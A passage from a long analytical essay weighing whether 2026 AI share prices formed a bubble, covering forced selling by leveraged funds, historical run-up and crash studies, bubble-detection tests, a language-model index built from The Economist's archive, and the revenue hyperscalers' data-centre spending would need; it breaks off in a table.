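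3. These companies now depend on outside money. AFP noted that six months earlier they had been buying back their own shares, and now they were borrowing. The January essay by Grantham and Chancellor cites a Reuters count in which yearly debt issues tied to AI and data centres rose from $166 billion in 2023 to $625 billion in 2025. That is measured, but "depend" is a judgment. The hyperscalers have large profits and could build more slowly if lenders withdrew, while a start-up without profits could not.

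4. Savers everywhere hold the shares. This is measured, and it is the best-supported step. Many Americans own shares through their retirement accounts, and Chancellor reports that shares made up a higher proportion of American household wealth than ever before.

5. A fall would therefore do unprecedented harm. This is a judgment, and it goes beyond the other four steps. AFP's reason for it is that the dot-com bust mostly wiped out smaller companies, whereas a crash now would hit some of the largest in the world. But lost share value becomes wider economic harm only if households, lenders or employers respond badly to it. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that when shareholders rather than lenders pay for an innovation boom, they can lose heavily without giving policymakers much reason for concern. The column makes an exception for AI investment that relies on bank credit, and for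 a boom that encourages risk-taking elsewhere in the financial system.

The conclusion needs all of these steps, and four of them contain a judgment. Someone who gave each judgment a 70% chance of being right, assuming the ones before it were right, would give the whole argument a chance of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

The 70% is only an illustration, but a person can find every step likely and still think a record bust unlikely. That person might also prepare for one, because a one-in-four chance of the worst crash in history would be reason enough for someone close to retirement to own fewer shares.

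## The case that June was a correction, or that the boom had further to run

Many investors kept their AI shares through June, for different reasons. Some thought that profits justified the long rise and that June was a pause in it. Others agreed with Grantham that AI shares were in a bubble, but expected it to grow before it burst. The two groups disagreed about 2027, but both forecast higher prices for the rest of 2026, so the S&P 500's record in early October could not show which was right.

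### An ordinary correction

Christian Stocker of UniCredit blamed the June falls on profit-taking, higher rates, a test of valuations and "flow-driven positioning", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Positioning means who already owns a share, how much they own, and whether they borrowed to buy it. It can push a price down a long way even if nobody has changed their mind about the company's profits.

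Take a fund that promises twice the daily return of a single chip share. With $100 million from its investors, it borrows another $100 million and holds $200 million of the share. If the share falls 10%, the holding shrinks to $180 million, the debt stays at $100 million, and the investors have $80 million left. Twice that is $160 million, so the fund has to sell $20 million of shares that day. For a fund that multiplies returns by *L*,

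forced sale = *L* × (*L* − 1) × percentage fall × investors' money

SK hynix fell 12.47% on 23 June. A fund designed to return twice the stock's daily move would have had to sell shares worth about a quarter of its investors' money, regardless of its managers' view of memory chips. People who buy shares with a broker's loan face similar pressure to sell, because the broker demands money when the shares' value falls too low relative to the loan. If most funds already own a stock, few buyers remain when some of them have to sell.

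On 24 June, JPMorgan's analysts warned of "crowded Momentum positioning", meaning that too many investors held the shares that had risen fastest, and saw a high probability that those shares would suddenly crash. Fortune reports that in the same note they raised their year-end forecast for the S&P 500 from 7,600 to 7,800 because they expected strong earnings.

A fall that comes only from forced selling should reverse once the selling stops, since the companies will earn as much as before. Seoul's 22% rebound after 8 June fits this well. The fall of 23 June fits it less well because, according to Fortune, it followed a statement from SK hynix that it planned to slow its AI memory business, which is news about profits. Positioning may explain why the Korean market lost as much as a tenth of its value, but not why it fell at all.

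The formula also applies to rising prices. After a 10% gain, the same fund has to buy $20 million of shares. If positioning made the June falls too steep, it had probably made the spring rise too steep as well, and the lower prices may have been closer to fair value. Stocker's reading is a good reason not to treat a bad week as proof of a crash, but it is little evidence of whether the prices before that week were fair.

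### Fredberg's comparison with the 1990s

Brent Fredberg of Brandes Investment Partners pointed to the companies' modest debt and said speculation was less wild than in the late 1990s. Brandes looks for shares that are cheap relative to a company's profits and assets, so Fredberg had no obvious interest in defending expensive technology shares.

Internet share prices were extreme in the late 1990s. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) cites an estimate of what it would have taken to justify them at the peak. The whole sector, several hundred companies, would have had to increase its earnings faster than some of the fastest-growing individual companies ever had, and investors would have had to accept a 0% return for decades. In 2026, by contrast, most of the largest AI companies were very profitable, with the obvious exception of SpaceX, which had large losses.

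Fredberg also saw risks. He said that technology companies' investments in their own customers, known as circular financing, "can lead to problems down the road", and he called the market "very skittish". His point about debt describes its level in June, when the companies had only recently switched from buying back shares to borrowing, and modest debt that is growing quickly may not stay modest.

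By November there was more evidence of speculation. Owen Lamont, the Acadian fund manager who had criticised earnings forecasts in June, watches whether companies are selling their own shares, since executives know their businesses well and like to sell when the price is high. According to Lamont's figures in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026), American companies bought back $69 billion more in shares than they issued in the year to November 2025. In the year to 12 November 2026, they issued $2.4 trillion more than they bought back.

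Most of that was SpaceX, which Lamont counted at its full market value of $2.2 trillion when it went public. Without SpaceX the figure drops to $192 billion. The Magnificent Seven technology companies issued a net $276 billion, so the rest of the market was still buying back about $84 billion of shares. The sellers were therefore mostly companies with data centres to pay for. Lamont was not sure whether they sold because their shares were overpriced or because they needed the money ("Could be both"). In January he had said there was no bubble yet. He now put the chance of one at 70%, but still called the market "not absurdly overvalued". This weakens Fredberg's comparison but does not overturn it.

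### The correction view in November

American shares fell again in the autumn, far enough to count as a correction, but most Wall Street forecasters still expected the rise to resume. 中财网's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026), a Chinese report on a Reuters poll of 42 strategists, analysts and fund managers, gives a median forecast of 8,150 for the S&P 500 at the end of 2027, 12.6% above its close on 23 November. The forecasters expected profits to grow by 16.4% in 2027 and did not expect a recession. They also thought investors had plenty of cash available to buy shares, and that valuations were below their five-year and ten-year averages.

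The claim about valuations is surprising because in June John Higgins, an adviser at the research firm Capital Economics, had found American shares at their most expensive since the dot-com boom. Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026) reports that Higgins put the ten-year price-to-earnings ratio, the measure Chancellor uses, above 40. Prices had fallen somewhat by November, but the choice of earnings probably explains more of the difference. Higgins's ratio divides the price by average earnings over the past decade, while strategists usually divide it by the earnings they expect over the next year. If a share costs $200 and the company earned an average of $5 a share over the past decade, Higgins's ratio is 40. If analysts expect earnings of $10 next year, the strategists' ratio is 20. But if the company then earns only $7, the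 buyer will have paid almost 29 times earnings.

A mid-year version of the argument has a similar weakness. Continuum Economics' *Equities Outlook* put the technology sector's valuation in the middle of its range for 2020 to 2026. That range includes the bubble Grantham identified in 2021 and the highs of 2025, so a valuation in the middle of it may not be low.

The deeper problem for the correction view is that most of the reasons for it depend on AI. Barclays forecast 8,700 for 2027, above the poll's median. According to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026), the bank said the economy rested on consumers, company profits and AI investment, but its strategists thought the other supports would be "irrelevant" if the AI trade was really unwinding. Forecasts of strong profits and no recession therefore cannot count as separate evidence that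 AI shares are safe. The optimists in the Reuters poll answered that AI spending would keep lifting profits, in which case June and November were both corrections.

### A last steep rise

Capital Economics, where Higgins works, thought a bubble was "close to bursting" but expected a last "blow-off phase" first. In a forecast that Fortune reported on 26 June, the firm had the S&P 500 ending 2026 at 8,250, 12% above its level that day, and then falling 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027.

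James Reilly, the firm's senior markets economist, argued that a crash was coming because swings as violent as June's had previously occurred only in long market declines, such as those during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and the global crisis of 2008. He added that chip shares had been "the only game in town", so the whole market would be in trouble if chipmakers struggled, and that news from one Korean company had just pulled down shares around the world. The firm accepted that strong earnings had driven the boom so far, unlike in the dot-com years, but thought investors now expected too much.

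These reasons to expect a fall don't explain why prices should first rise another 12%. Higgins had given a reason two years earlier, saying that bubbles grow fastest near the end because investors are most excited then (The Wealth Advisor, 2024). The dot-com boom did end that way. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the most expensive fifth of Nasdaq shares gained almost 100% between the end of September 1999 and February 2000. But the pattern is hard to use because people can identify the final stage of a bubble only after it has ended.

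The forecast also offers investors less than it first seems to. Someone who bought the index on 26 June would gain 12% by selling at 8,250, but lose 12% by holding until the end of 2027. Before dividends and interest, they would need about an even chance of selling at the top to break even on average.

Capital Economics was right for a long time about the market's direction but wrong about its timing. In 2024 the firm expected the S&P 500 to peak at 6,500 in 2025 and the bubble to burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business. In its 2026 outlook, it moved the correction to 2027. By June 2026 the index was about 13% above the predicted peak, and the firm was forecasting that a crash would bring it back to 6,500. An investor who sold at 6,500 in 2025 to escape the bubble would therefore have avoided no loss, even if the 2027 crash came exactly as forecast.

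Part of the predicted rally did happen. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) gives the firm's early-November forecast that the index would end 2027 at 17% below its early-October peak. If the firm's target was still 6,500, the peak was about 7,830, and the index had made roughly half of the rise the firm forecast in June.

### Novogratz and other buyers of a bubble

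Mike Novogratz, founder of the cryptocurrency company Galaxy Digital and a former hedge-fund manager, went further than Capital Economics by urging investors to buy. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Billionaire CEO* that he did so at a conference in early October, where he also called AI the "biggest bubble of our lifetime." He argued that bubbles end spectacularly and that this one was not yet spectacular enough. He thought AI shares still looked cheap relative to earnings, and that rising long-term interest rates would slow the rally without stopping it. He also expected no American government to restrain AI, because both parties see the race with China as a matter of survival.

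Novogratz said almost the same thing about cryptocurrencies in November 2017. He called them "the biggest bubble of our lifetimes" while preparing a $500 million fund to invest in them, according to FA Magazine. Bitcoin had just reached $9,900. It roughly doubled within three weeks, but a year later it cost about $4,000. Novogratz was right that it was a bubble with further to rise, but anyone who bought that day and held for a year lost about 60%. Bitcoin later rose far above $9,900, so buyers who held for several years could still come out ahead. Galaxy also has a stake in the AI boom, since it leases data-centre space in Texas to the AI cloud company CoreWeave.

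Other well-known investors took a milder version of this position in October. Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said that investors were almost certainly in an AI bubble but did not tell them to leave, according to 钛媒体's *对冲基金一哥：AI“几乎肯定”处于泡沫中*. Joachim Klement of the British investment bank Panmure Liberum expected the bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028 and the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 5,000, a fall of 36%, but he advised clients not to sell yet. His forecast gives investors little to plan around, because he had cut it by 40% in about three weeks. *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* (卞, 2026) reports that it was still 8,300 in mid-September.

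### Why a rational investor may hold an overpriced share

Many economists once thought that professional investors would never keep buying shares they believed were in a bubble. Suppose everyone knew that a bubble would burst on 31 December. Nobody would want to own the shares after 30 December, so the price would collapse that day instead. Knowing this, people would sell on 29 December, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the bubble could never begin.

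Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, showed that this reasoning fails if traders do not know when the others will sell. In their model, a safe investment grows at a rate *r* and share prices grow at a faster rate *g*. At first, good news about companies justifies the faster growth. At some unknown moment it stops doing so, but overconfident buyers keep pushing prices up. If fair value grows only at the safe rate from then on, after *t* years the overpriced part of the share price is

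bubble's share of the price = 1 − e^(−(*g* − *r*)*t*)

If prices grow 20% a year and a safe investment returns 4%, the bubble makes up 15% of the price after one year and 38% after three.

Professional traders notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows whether they noticed early or late. Prices collapse to their fair value once a certain fraction of these traders, which the paper calls *κ* (kappa), have sold, because the overconfident buyers cannot absorb any more shares. A single trader is too small to burst the bubble. Selling very early gives up most of the gains, and selling too late loses them all. It therefore pays to hold the shares as long as

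chance of a crash × bubble's share of the price < extra return from holding

where the chance and the return both cover the same short period. In the example, holding shares earns about 1.3% a month more than the safe investment. After one year a crash would cost 15%, so a trader should stay until the chance of a crash in the coming month reaches about 9%. After three years a crash would cost 38%, and the trader should leave once the chance reaches 3.5%. A trader can thus be certain that shares are overpriced and still be right to hold them, though the case for holding gets weaker as the bubble grows.

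If traders' opinions about the timing differ widely enough, too few of them ever sell at once to burst the bubble, and it grows to the maximum size the model allows. If their opinions are closer, their selling bursts it sooner, but only after it has grown for a considerable time.

In this model, minor public news can have large effects because it gives traders a moment to sell together, even if it contains little information about future profits. A sudden price drop can do the same. This may be why SK hynix's plans for memory chips moved shares in New York. But Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that a bubble exists and ask how it survives, so their model supports Novogratz's advice only if he was right about the bubble and about how much longer it would last.

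### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel tested whether professionals behave this way. They studied 53 hedge-fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly lists of American shareholdings that large investors must file with the regulator. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998 so the sample would not favour those who later succeeded. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

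When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their shareholdings in these companies, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. They had raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in one quarter of 1999, just before the last surge. The filings do not show bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined the funds' returns and found that such bets had not cancelled out the technology holdings.

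The managers' timing suggests that they had noticed the bubble. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling afterwards. Their technology shares beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other shares had no such advantage. The data cover only twelve quarters, so the 4.5% could be luck, and Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work mainly descriptive.

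Two funds from the dot-com boom show the risks of selling early and of buying late. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management thought technology shares were irrational and sold almost all of them in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of Tiger's main funds in the last three months of that year, and Robertson announced its liquidation in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. George Soros's firm instead raised its technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% in one quarter. It attracted new money and then lost heavily when prices fell. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed its main fund, resigned in April 2000. He said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," comparing the boom to a baseball game that ended sooner than they expected.

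Soros's firm survived and Tiger's fund did not, which gives professional managers a strong reason to stay in a bubble. If they sell early, their clients may leave long before the bubble bursts. People investing their own savings have no clients to lose, so they have less reason to follow the professionals.

### Getting out in time

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, at most the fraction *κ* of the professionals who ride a bubble can sell before it bursts, and they profit at the expense of whoever buys from them. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that when technology share prices turned in March 2000, institutions sold broadly while individuals bought faster than before. Small investors in Seoul were also net buyers on 23 June 2026. Public advice to buy into a bubble cannot work for everyone who hears it, and it is least likely to work for those who hear it last.

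Those who recommend riding the bubble reply that they have a plan for leaving. Novogratz watches for three signals: shares and the dollar falling together, a jump in bond yields, and foreigners selling American government bonds. Tiarsmith judged that two of them had appeared by 19 October, less than two weeks after Novogratz spoke. By then Nvidia had already lost more than a tenth of its market value. Tiarsmith's summary cited inflation of 3.7%, a 6% fall in Nvidia's shares and higher odds of an interest-rate rise. None of these exactly matches any of the three signals, so an investor following the plan would have had to decide whether they counted.

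Klement gives his clients a clearer rule, which is to move into food, tobacco and drug stocks when the S&P 500 falls below its average over the past 200 days. Such a rule would have worked fairly well after March 2000, when the Nasdaq took two and a half years to reach its low. It offers less protection against a sudden crash, and the more people follow it, the more of them will try to sell on the same day.

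## Whether a bubble can be recognised before it bursts

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that anyone can recognise a bubble before it bursts, which anyone planning to leave in time would have to do. "The word bubble drives me nuts, frankly," he said in a 2013 interview quoted in Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, and challenged other economists to predict the next one.

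Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". This is stricter than the usual definition because the decline must be predictable. Fama considers the term useful only if some sign visible beforehand distinguishes price rises that end in a crash from those that don't. Histories of famous bubbles cannot show whether such a sign exists because they leave out the booms that kept going. American health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

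### Forty industries that doubled

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested the objection on 48 American industries, using share returns from 1926 to 2014. They defined a run-up as a two-year period in which an industry's shares rose at least 100% and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excluded recoveries from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

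"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. On average the 40 industries returned 7% in the following year and nothing over two years, about the same as the whole market over those two years. To that extent Fama was right. But the two-year average combines the industries that crashed, which lost 42%, with the others, which gained 46%.

The odds of a crash also rose with the size of the run-up. In the table, a "further boom" means the industry beat Treasury bills (short-term loans to the American government) by at least 40% over the next two years.

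| Minimum rise in two years, and minimum lead over the market | Run-ups in US industries | Share that crashed | Share with a further boom | Share that crashed outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 67% |

Across all industries and dates, the chance of a crash within two years was 14%. A crash was almost four times as likely after a doubling, even though the average return relative to the market was no lower.

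That comparison with the market makes the results look better than they were for investors, because the market itself did badly after these run-ups. Over two years, the 40 industries returned 10% less than Treasury bills, whereas an American industry normally beats bills by about 21%. With so few cases, the 10% shortfall could easily be chance.

The 40 cases are also not all independent, because several belong to the same event. Four of the 21 crashes came from the boom of the late 1920s, and at least four from the dot-com years. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis for sectors outside the United States and found 107 run-ups, half of which crashed. That supports the American result, though many of these run-ups also belong to the dot-com boom or the commodity boom of 2007.

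In June 2026 the largest American AI companies were not clearly in the rows of the table with high crash rates. Nvidia's shares had gained 45% in a year and the S&P 500 about 21%. At those rates, Nvidia would rise 110% in two years but beat the index by only 64 percentage points. An industry with those gains would appear only in the 50% row, where one run-up in five crashed. Shares in the two big South Korean memory-chip makers had risen much faster.

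### Booms in whole countries

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied national stock markets instead of industries and found much more reassuring results. NBER's *Market Bubbles* (2016) describes the sample as 42 markets between 1900 and 2014, with 3,514 yearly returns after inflation. A boom meant a doubling in one calendar year, and a crash meant a fall of at least half.

There were 58 such booms. In the following year, four of the markets halved and four doubled again (6.9% each). Over five years, ten halved (17%) and thirteen doubled (22%). A looser definition, a doubling over three years, covers 346 booms, including the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Markets halved within five years after 9.8% of these booms, barely more than the 8.4% after any three-year period. Goetzmann concludes that bubbles are "booms that went bad", and that most booms do not go bad.

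The two studies leave different impressions partly because a national market contains many industries, which seldom all collapse together. They also define a crash differently. Suppose an index stands at 100 when a boom ends, climbs to 160 the next year and drops to 96 the year after. Greenwood and colleagues would record a crash because the index fell 40% from its peak, a heavy loss for anyone who bought there. Goetzmann would not, because the index is only 4% below its level when the boom ended.

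*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) combines the two approaches. It applies the industry test to data from 1871 to 1938 and extends the original series to 2024. Average prices were again roughly flat after a run-up. After an industry had doubled in 12 months, both a crash and another boom became more likely. Greenwood and colleagues, however, found a shift towards losses after their two-year run-ups, so it is still unclear whether a boom makes bad outcomes more likely than good ones.

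For the American market as a whole, the same paper counts 394 months since 1792 in which large shares stood at least 50% higher than three years before. Another 50% gain followed within five years in 144 of those months, and a fall that wiped out the whole earlier gain followed in 50. June 2026 would qualify, as the S&P 500 had risen by roughly two-thirds in three years. But many of the 394 months fall within the same few events, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn against calculating precise odds from them.

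Their definition of a bust is also demanding. A full reversal would have taken the S&P 500 back to around 4,400, about 40% below its level in late June. A fall to 5,000, which Joachim Klement forecasts for the end of 2027, would not count as a bust, although it would be a disaster for many investors.

### A test for explosive prices

Run-up studies measure how far prices have risen. A test published in 2015 by the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu measures whether prices are feeding on their own growth. It starts from a simple equation:

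*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *a* + *b* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + error

Here *y*ₜ is the price in month *t*, often divided by dividends or earnings so that ordinary growth in the business does not count as a bubble. The important number is *b*. If *b* is zero, the price level does not help predict the next change, which is what most economists expect of a share price. If *b* is below zero, high prices tend to fall back. If it is above zero, the higher the price, the faster it rises. With *a* at zero and *b* at 0.03, a ratio of 50 would tend to rise by 1.5 in the next month, and a ratio of 100 by 3.

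The full test has five steps.

1. Choose a final month and estimate *b* by regression, the standard method of fitting such an equation to data. The data run from some earlier starting month to the final one.
2. Divide the estimate of *b* by its margin of error. A large positive result means that *b* is unlikely to be above zero by luck.
3. Repeat this for every possible starting month that leaves enough data, and keep the largest result.
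4. Compare it with a threshold from simulated prices that have no bubble in them. The threshold has to be higher than for a single regression, because the largest of many results will often look impressive by chance.
5. Move the final month forward and start again. A bubble begins, by this test, when the result rises above the threshold, and ends when it drops below.

The many starting months are needed because a single regression over a long period can miss a bubble. If a price rises from 100 to 300 and then falls back to 100, high prices come before falls as well as rises, so the estimate of *b* for the whole period may be near zero or negative. A regression over only the climb will detect the explosive growth.

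The test can run while prices are still rising and does not depend on a list of famous bubbles, so it partly meets Fama's demand for a systematic method. It is less helpful for predicting when the rise will end. For American shares, it dates the start of the dot-com episode to 1995, about five years before the peak.

The test also cannot show whether an accelerating price is a mistake. If investors learn month after month that a technology will earn more than they thought, the price may accelerate for good reasons. The result therefore depends on which measure of earnings the analyst divides the price by. In the year to June 2026 the S&P 500 rose 21%, while FactSet expected second-quarter earnings to be 38% higher than a year before. The price of a dollar of current earnings had therefore fallen by about 12%, which leaves little for the test to detect. Dividing by average earnings over ten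 years would give a different result, because that average rises slowly and the ratio was above 40. Which measure is better depends on whether the new profits will last, and the test cannot determine that.

### Lamont's four signs

Owen Lamont, the Acadian fund manager and former finance professor, looks at what people in the market believe and do as well as at prices. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, lists Lamont's "Four Horsemen":

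- overvaluation, meaning prices that are high compared with what companies earn
- bubble beliefs, such as the conviction that shares will go on rising
- equity issuance, or companies selling new shares
- inflows, as new investors put money into the market

At the start of February 2026, Lamont counted three of the four signs of a bubble but still said there wasn't one. The missing sign was heavy share issuance. Companies were buying back about $1 trillion of shares and issuing few new ones. (Most new shares must not have been subtracted from the $1 trillion, since Lamont later put buybacks minus new shares at only $69 billion for the year to November 2025.) "I don't see the smart money acting like there's a bubble," he told Fortune, adding that perhaps he should say there was no bubble yet.

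The verdict depended on whether companies were issuing shares, because high prices, excitement and new investors can all accompany a boom that profits later justify. Executives who thought their company's shares were too cheap would rather buy them back than issue more.

By June the missing sign had begun to appear, as Alphabet was selling new shares and SpaceX was about to make the largest share listing of the year. In the week before SpaceX began trading, Lamont wrote on his blog that "the season of chaos is at hand". He was predicting turbulence but did not quite declare a bubble, and he did not give his 70% estimate until November.

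There is some historical evidence that share issuance helps identify a bubble. In the American run-ups that later crashed, 34% of the industry's companies had issued shares in the previous year, compared with 22% in those that did not crash. The evidence is fairly weak, however. Greenwood and colleagues examined eleven features of run-ups, and with that many, one or two may look useful by luck. Under their strictest correction for this, issuance falls well short of the usual standard of proof. Only acceleration, the tendency of a run-up to gather pace in its second year, comes close. Under a less strict correction, at least five features help predict returns.

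Their definition of an issuer also fits 2026 badly. A company counts if it has just gone public or if its number of shares has grown by 5% or more in a year. Alphabet would not count, because its $80 billion sale was less than 2% of its market value. SpaceX would count, but only as one company among hundreds. Lamont adds up dollars instead, which makes the same year look extraordinary. The past crashes are better evidence about many companies selling shares at once than about a few giants selling very large amounts, especially if those giants need the money for data centres.

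In the month when a run-up first met the definition, the American market was priced at about 25 times its ten-year average earnings in the cases that later crashed, compared with 19 times in the others. In June 2026 the ratio was above 40. Sales were growing rapidly in nearly all the run-ups, so sales growth, which optimists often cite as a defence, did not distinguish those that crashed from those that survived.

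Ruchir Sharma, an investor who chairs Rockefeller International, uses another list of four signs: overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage. The first two overlap with Lamont's signs. The other two cover the building of data centres and the debt that pays for it, which are not on Lamont's list. Sharma's list is therefore better suited to judging how much harm a bust might do. It is harder to apply before a bust because over-investment, unlike new share sales, cannot be counted as it happens. Over-investment means building more data centres than customers will pay for, and nobody knows that number during construction.

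### 170 years of The Economist

In late November 2026, researchers at London Business School and the University of Cambridge published a study that measures bubbles from the language of financial journalism. It put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% for September 2026. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash, while *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, gives 92% for the peak in 2000. A gap of three to five points is no reason to think the AI boom worse than the dot-com one.

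The researchers gave language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, about 796,000 articles from The Economist. The models picked out some 468,000 with real discussion of financial markets and scored each for signs of a bubble. 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) lists these signs as excessive speculation, worries about valuation, warnings from regulators and euphoria among investors. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that the researchers then compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the British railway mania of the 1840s. The archive behind the index runs from 1843 to 2013, and the researchers extended the index to 2026.

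Three statistical models turned the scores into probabilities. One, a dynamic factor model, gave 97%, and the other two gave about 40%. A dynamic factor model assumes that many measurements rise and fall together because of one hidden cause, and estimates that cause from them. A reader with no reason to prefer one model would be wrong to rely on the highest figure alone. The simple average of the three is about 59%.

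All three figures are estimates of the probability that September 2026 was a bubble month, given how journalists were writing. They are not the probability of an imminent crash, as The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*. London Business School blurred this difference in its own announcement, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026). The headline forecasts a collapse, but a high probability of being in a bubble does not establish that one is coming.

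The study also found that the press usually overstates the risk of a crash. Historically, the tone of financial reporting implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. The index therefore compares journalists' tone with their own past reporting, so it responds mainly to sharp rises in gloom rather than a constant level. Marco Grotteria, one of the researchers, says the useful question is whether journalists are "warning louder than usual", and he believes they are.

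The index picked up 74% of bubble periods. That is a good hit rate, but the value of an alarm also depends on how often it sounds in ordinary times. Suppose markets spend 15% of their time in bubbles. If the alarm also sounds in 10% of ordinary months, the chance that an alarm is right is

(0.74 × 0.15) / (0.74 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85) = 57%

If the alarm sounds in only 2% of ordinary months, the chance rises to 87%. The 15%, 10% and 2% are illustrative, but they show how much the chance depends on the rate of false alarms, even when the hit rate stays the same.

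The index may also seem better at recognising old bubbles than it would have been at the time. Language models learn from text written long after the events, so a model's score for an article from 1999 may reflect what happened in 2000, unless the researchers prevented this. Fama's objection also applies to the 22 bubbles, since historians chose them after they had burst.

Forecasting returns is a harder test because it does not depend on anyone's list of bubbles. According to 中财网, the index reduced the error in predictions of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%. A forecast that usually missed by 20 percentage points would now miss by about 18. This is useful to a fund that makes many forecasts, but far less dramatic than the 97% figure.

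### What a positive signal says about timing

The September reading would have been a well-timed warning, since it came shortly before the S&P 500's record in early October. But London Business School didn't announce the study until 25 November, about seven weeks after the record, when American shares were already in a correction.

A warning can come years before a bubble bursts. In December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller told Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, that share prices were irrationally high. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the S&P 500 roughly doubled over the next three years or so and then lost almost half its value. Shiller was right that a bubble was forming, but even at its lowest point after the crash, the index was above its level on the day of his warning. Someone who sold that day and waited for the bust could not have bought back at a lower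 price.

The delay before the peak varied widely among the 21 industry crashes. On average, prices rose another 30% and peaked six months after the run-up first met the definition. Computer hardware shares met it in March 1999 and rose another 113% over the next 17 months. Coal shares had already peaked when they met it in June 2008. In nine cases the crash began within three months, and the industry lost an average of 41% in the year after it met the definition. The other twelve industries, which crashed later, gained an average of 22% over the same period. The run-ups in the two groups were about the same size when they met the definition.

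Professional forecasters with the same market data disagree about how close a bubble is to bursting. On the same day in October 2025, the Bank of England warned of a higher risk that share prices would fall, while a Goldman Sachs report reached a different conclusion, according to *AI Bubble*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS.

A signal that raises the odds of a crash without dating it is a better reason to sell some shares than to sell all of them. An investor who sold out at each of the 40 American run-ups and bought Treasury bills would have earned an average of about 10% over two years, compared with nothing from holding on. But that difference is small enough to be luck, and in the 19 cases without a crash the investor would have missed an average gain of 46%. Selling half would have produced an average loss of about 16% in the industries that crashed and an average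 gain of about 28% in the others, including roughly 10% interest on the half in bills.

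## Whether AI earnings can justify the spending and the share prices

Nobody yet knows how much AI will earn, but we can estimate how much revenue the new data centres need and compare it with what customers already pay for AI.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

In June the four hyperscalers planned up to $720 billion of capital spending for 2026, including around $200 billion at Amazon, according to the Associated Press. By the end of October the planned range was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The table shows how the plans changed, using figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

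| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Together | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Microsoft lowered its spending plan because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut does not indicate weaker demand. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald, who has tracked these budgets for years, thinks the four will spend about $1 trillion.

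Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and even AWS does a lot of ordinary computing.

Free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending, shows the strain sooner than profits do. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European fine and a stock of chips for resale.

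### How much revenue one year's spending needs

A data centre has to earn back its cost before it wears out, and it has to pay its investors a return in the meantime. A rough formula for the revenue this takes is

yearly revenue needed = (spending / useful life + required return × spending) / margin before these costs

The margin is the part of each dollar of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the equipment. As an illustration, take $720 billion of spending, a useful life of five years, a return of 10% and a margin of 60%:

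(720 / 5 + 0.10 × 720) / 0.60 = (144 + 72) / 0.60 = $360 billion a year

The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts.

| Useful life | Yearly cost of the equipment | Yearly return at 10% | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $240bn | $72bn | $520bn |
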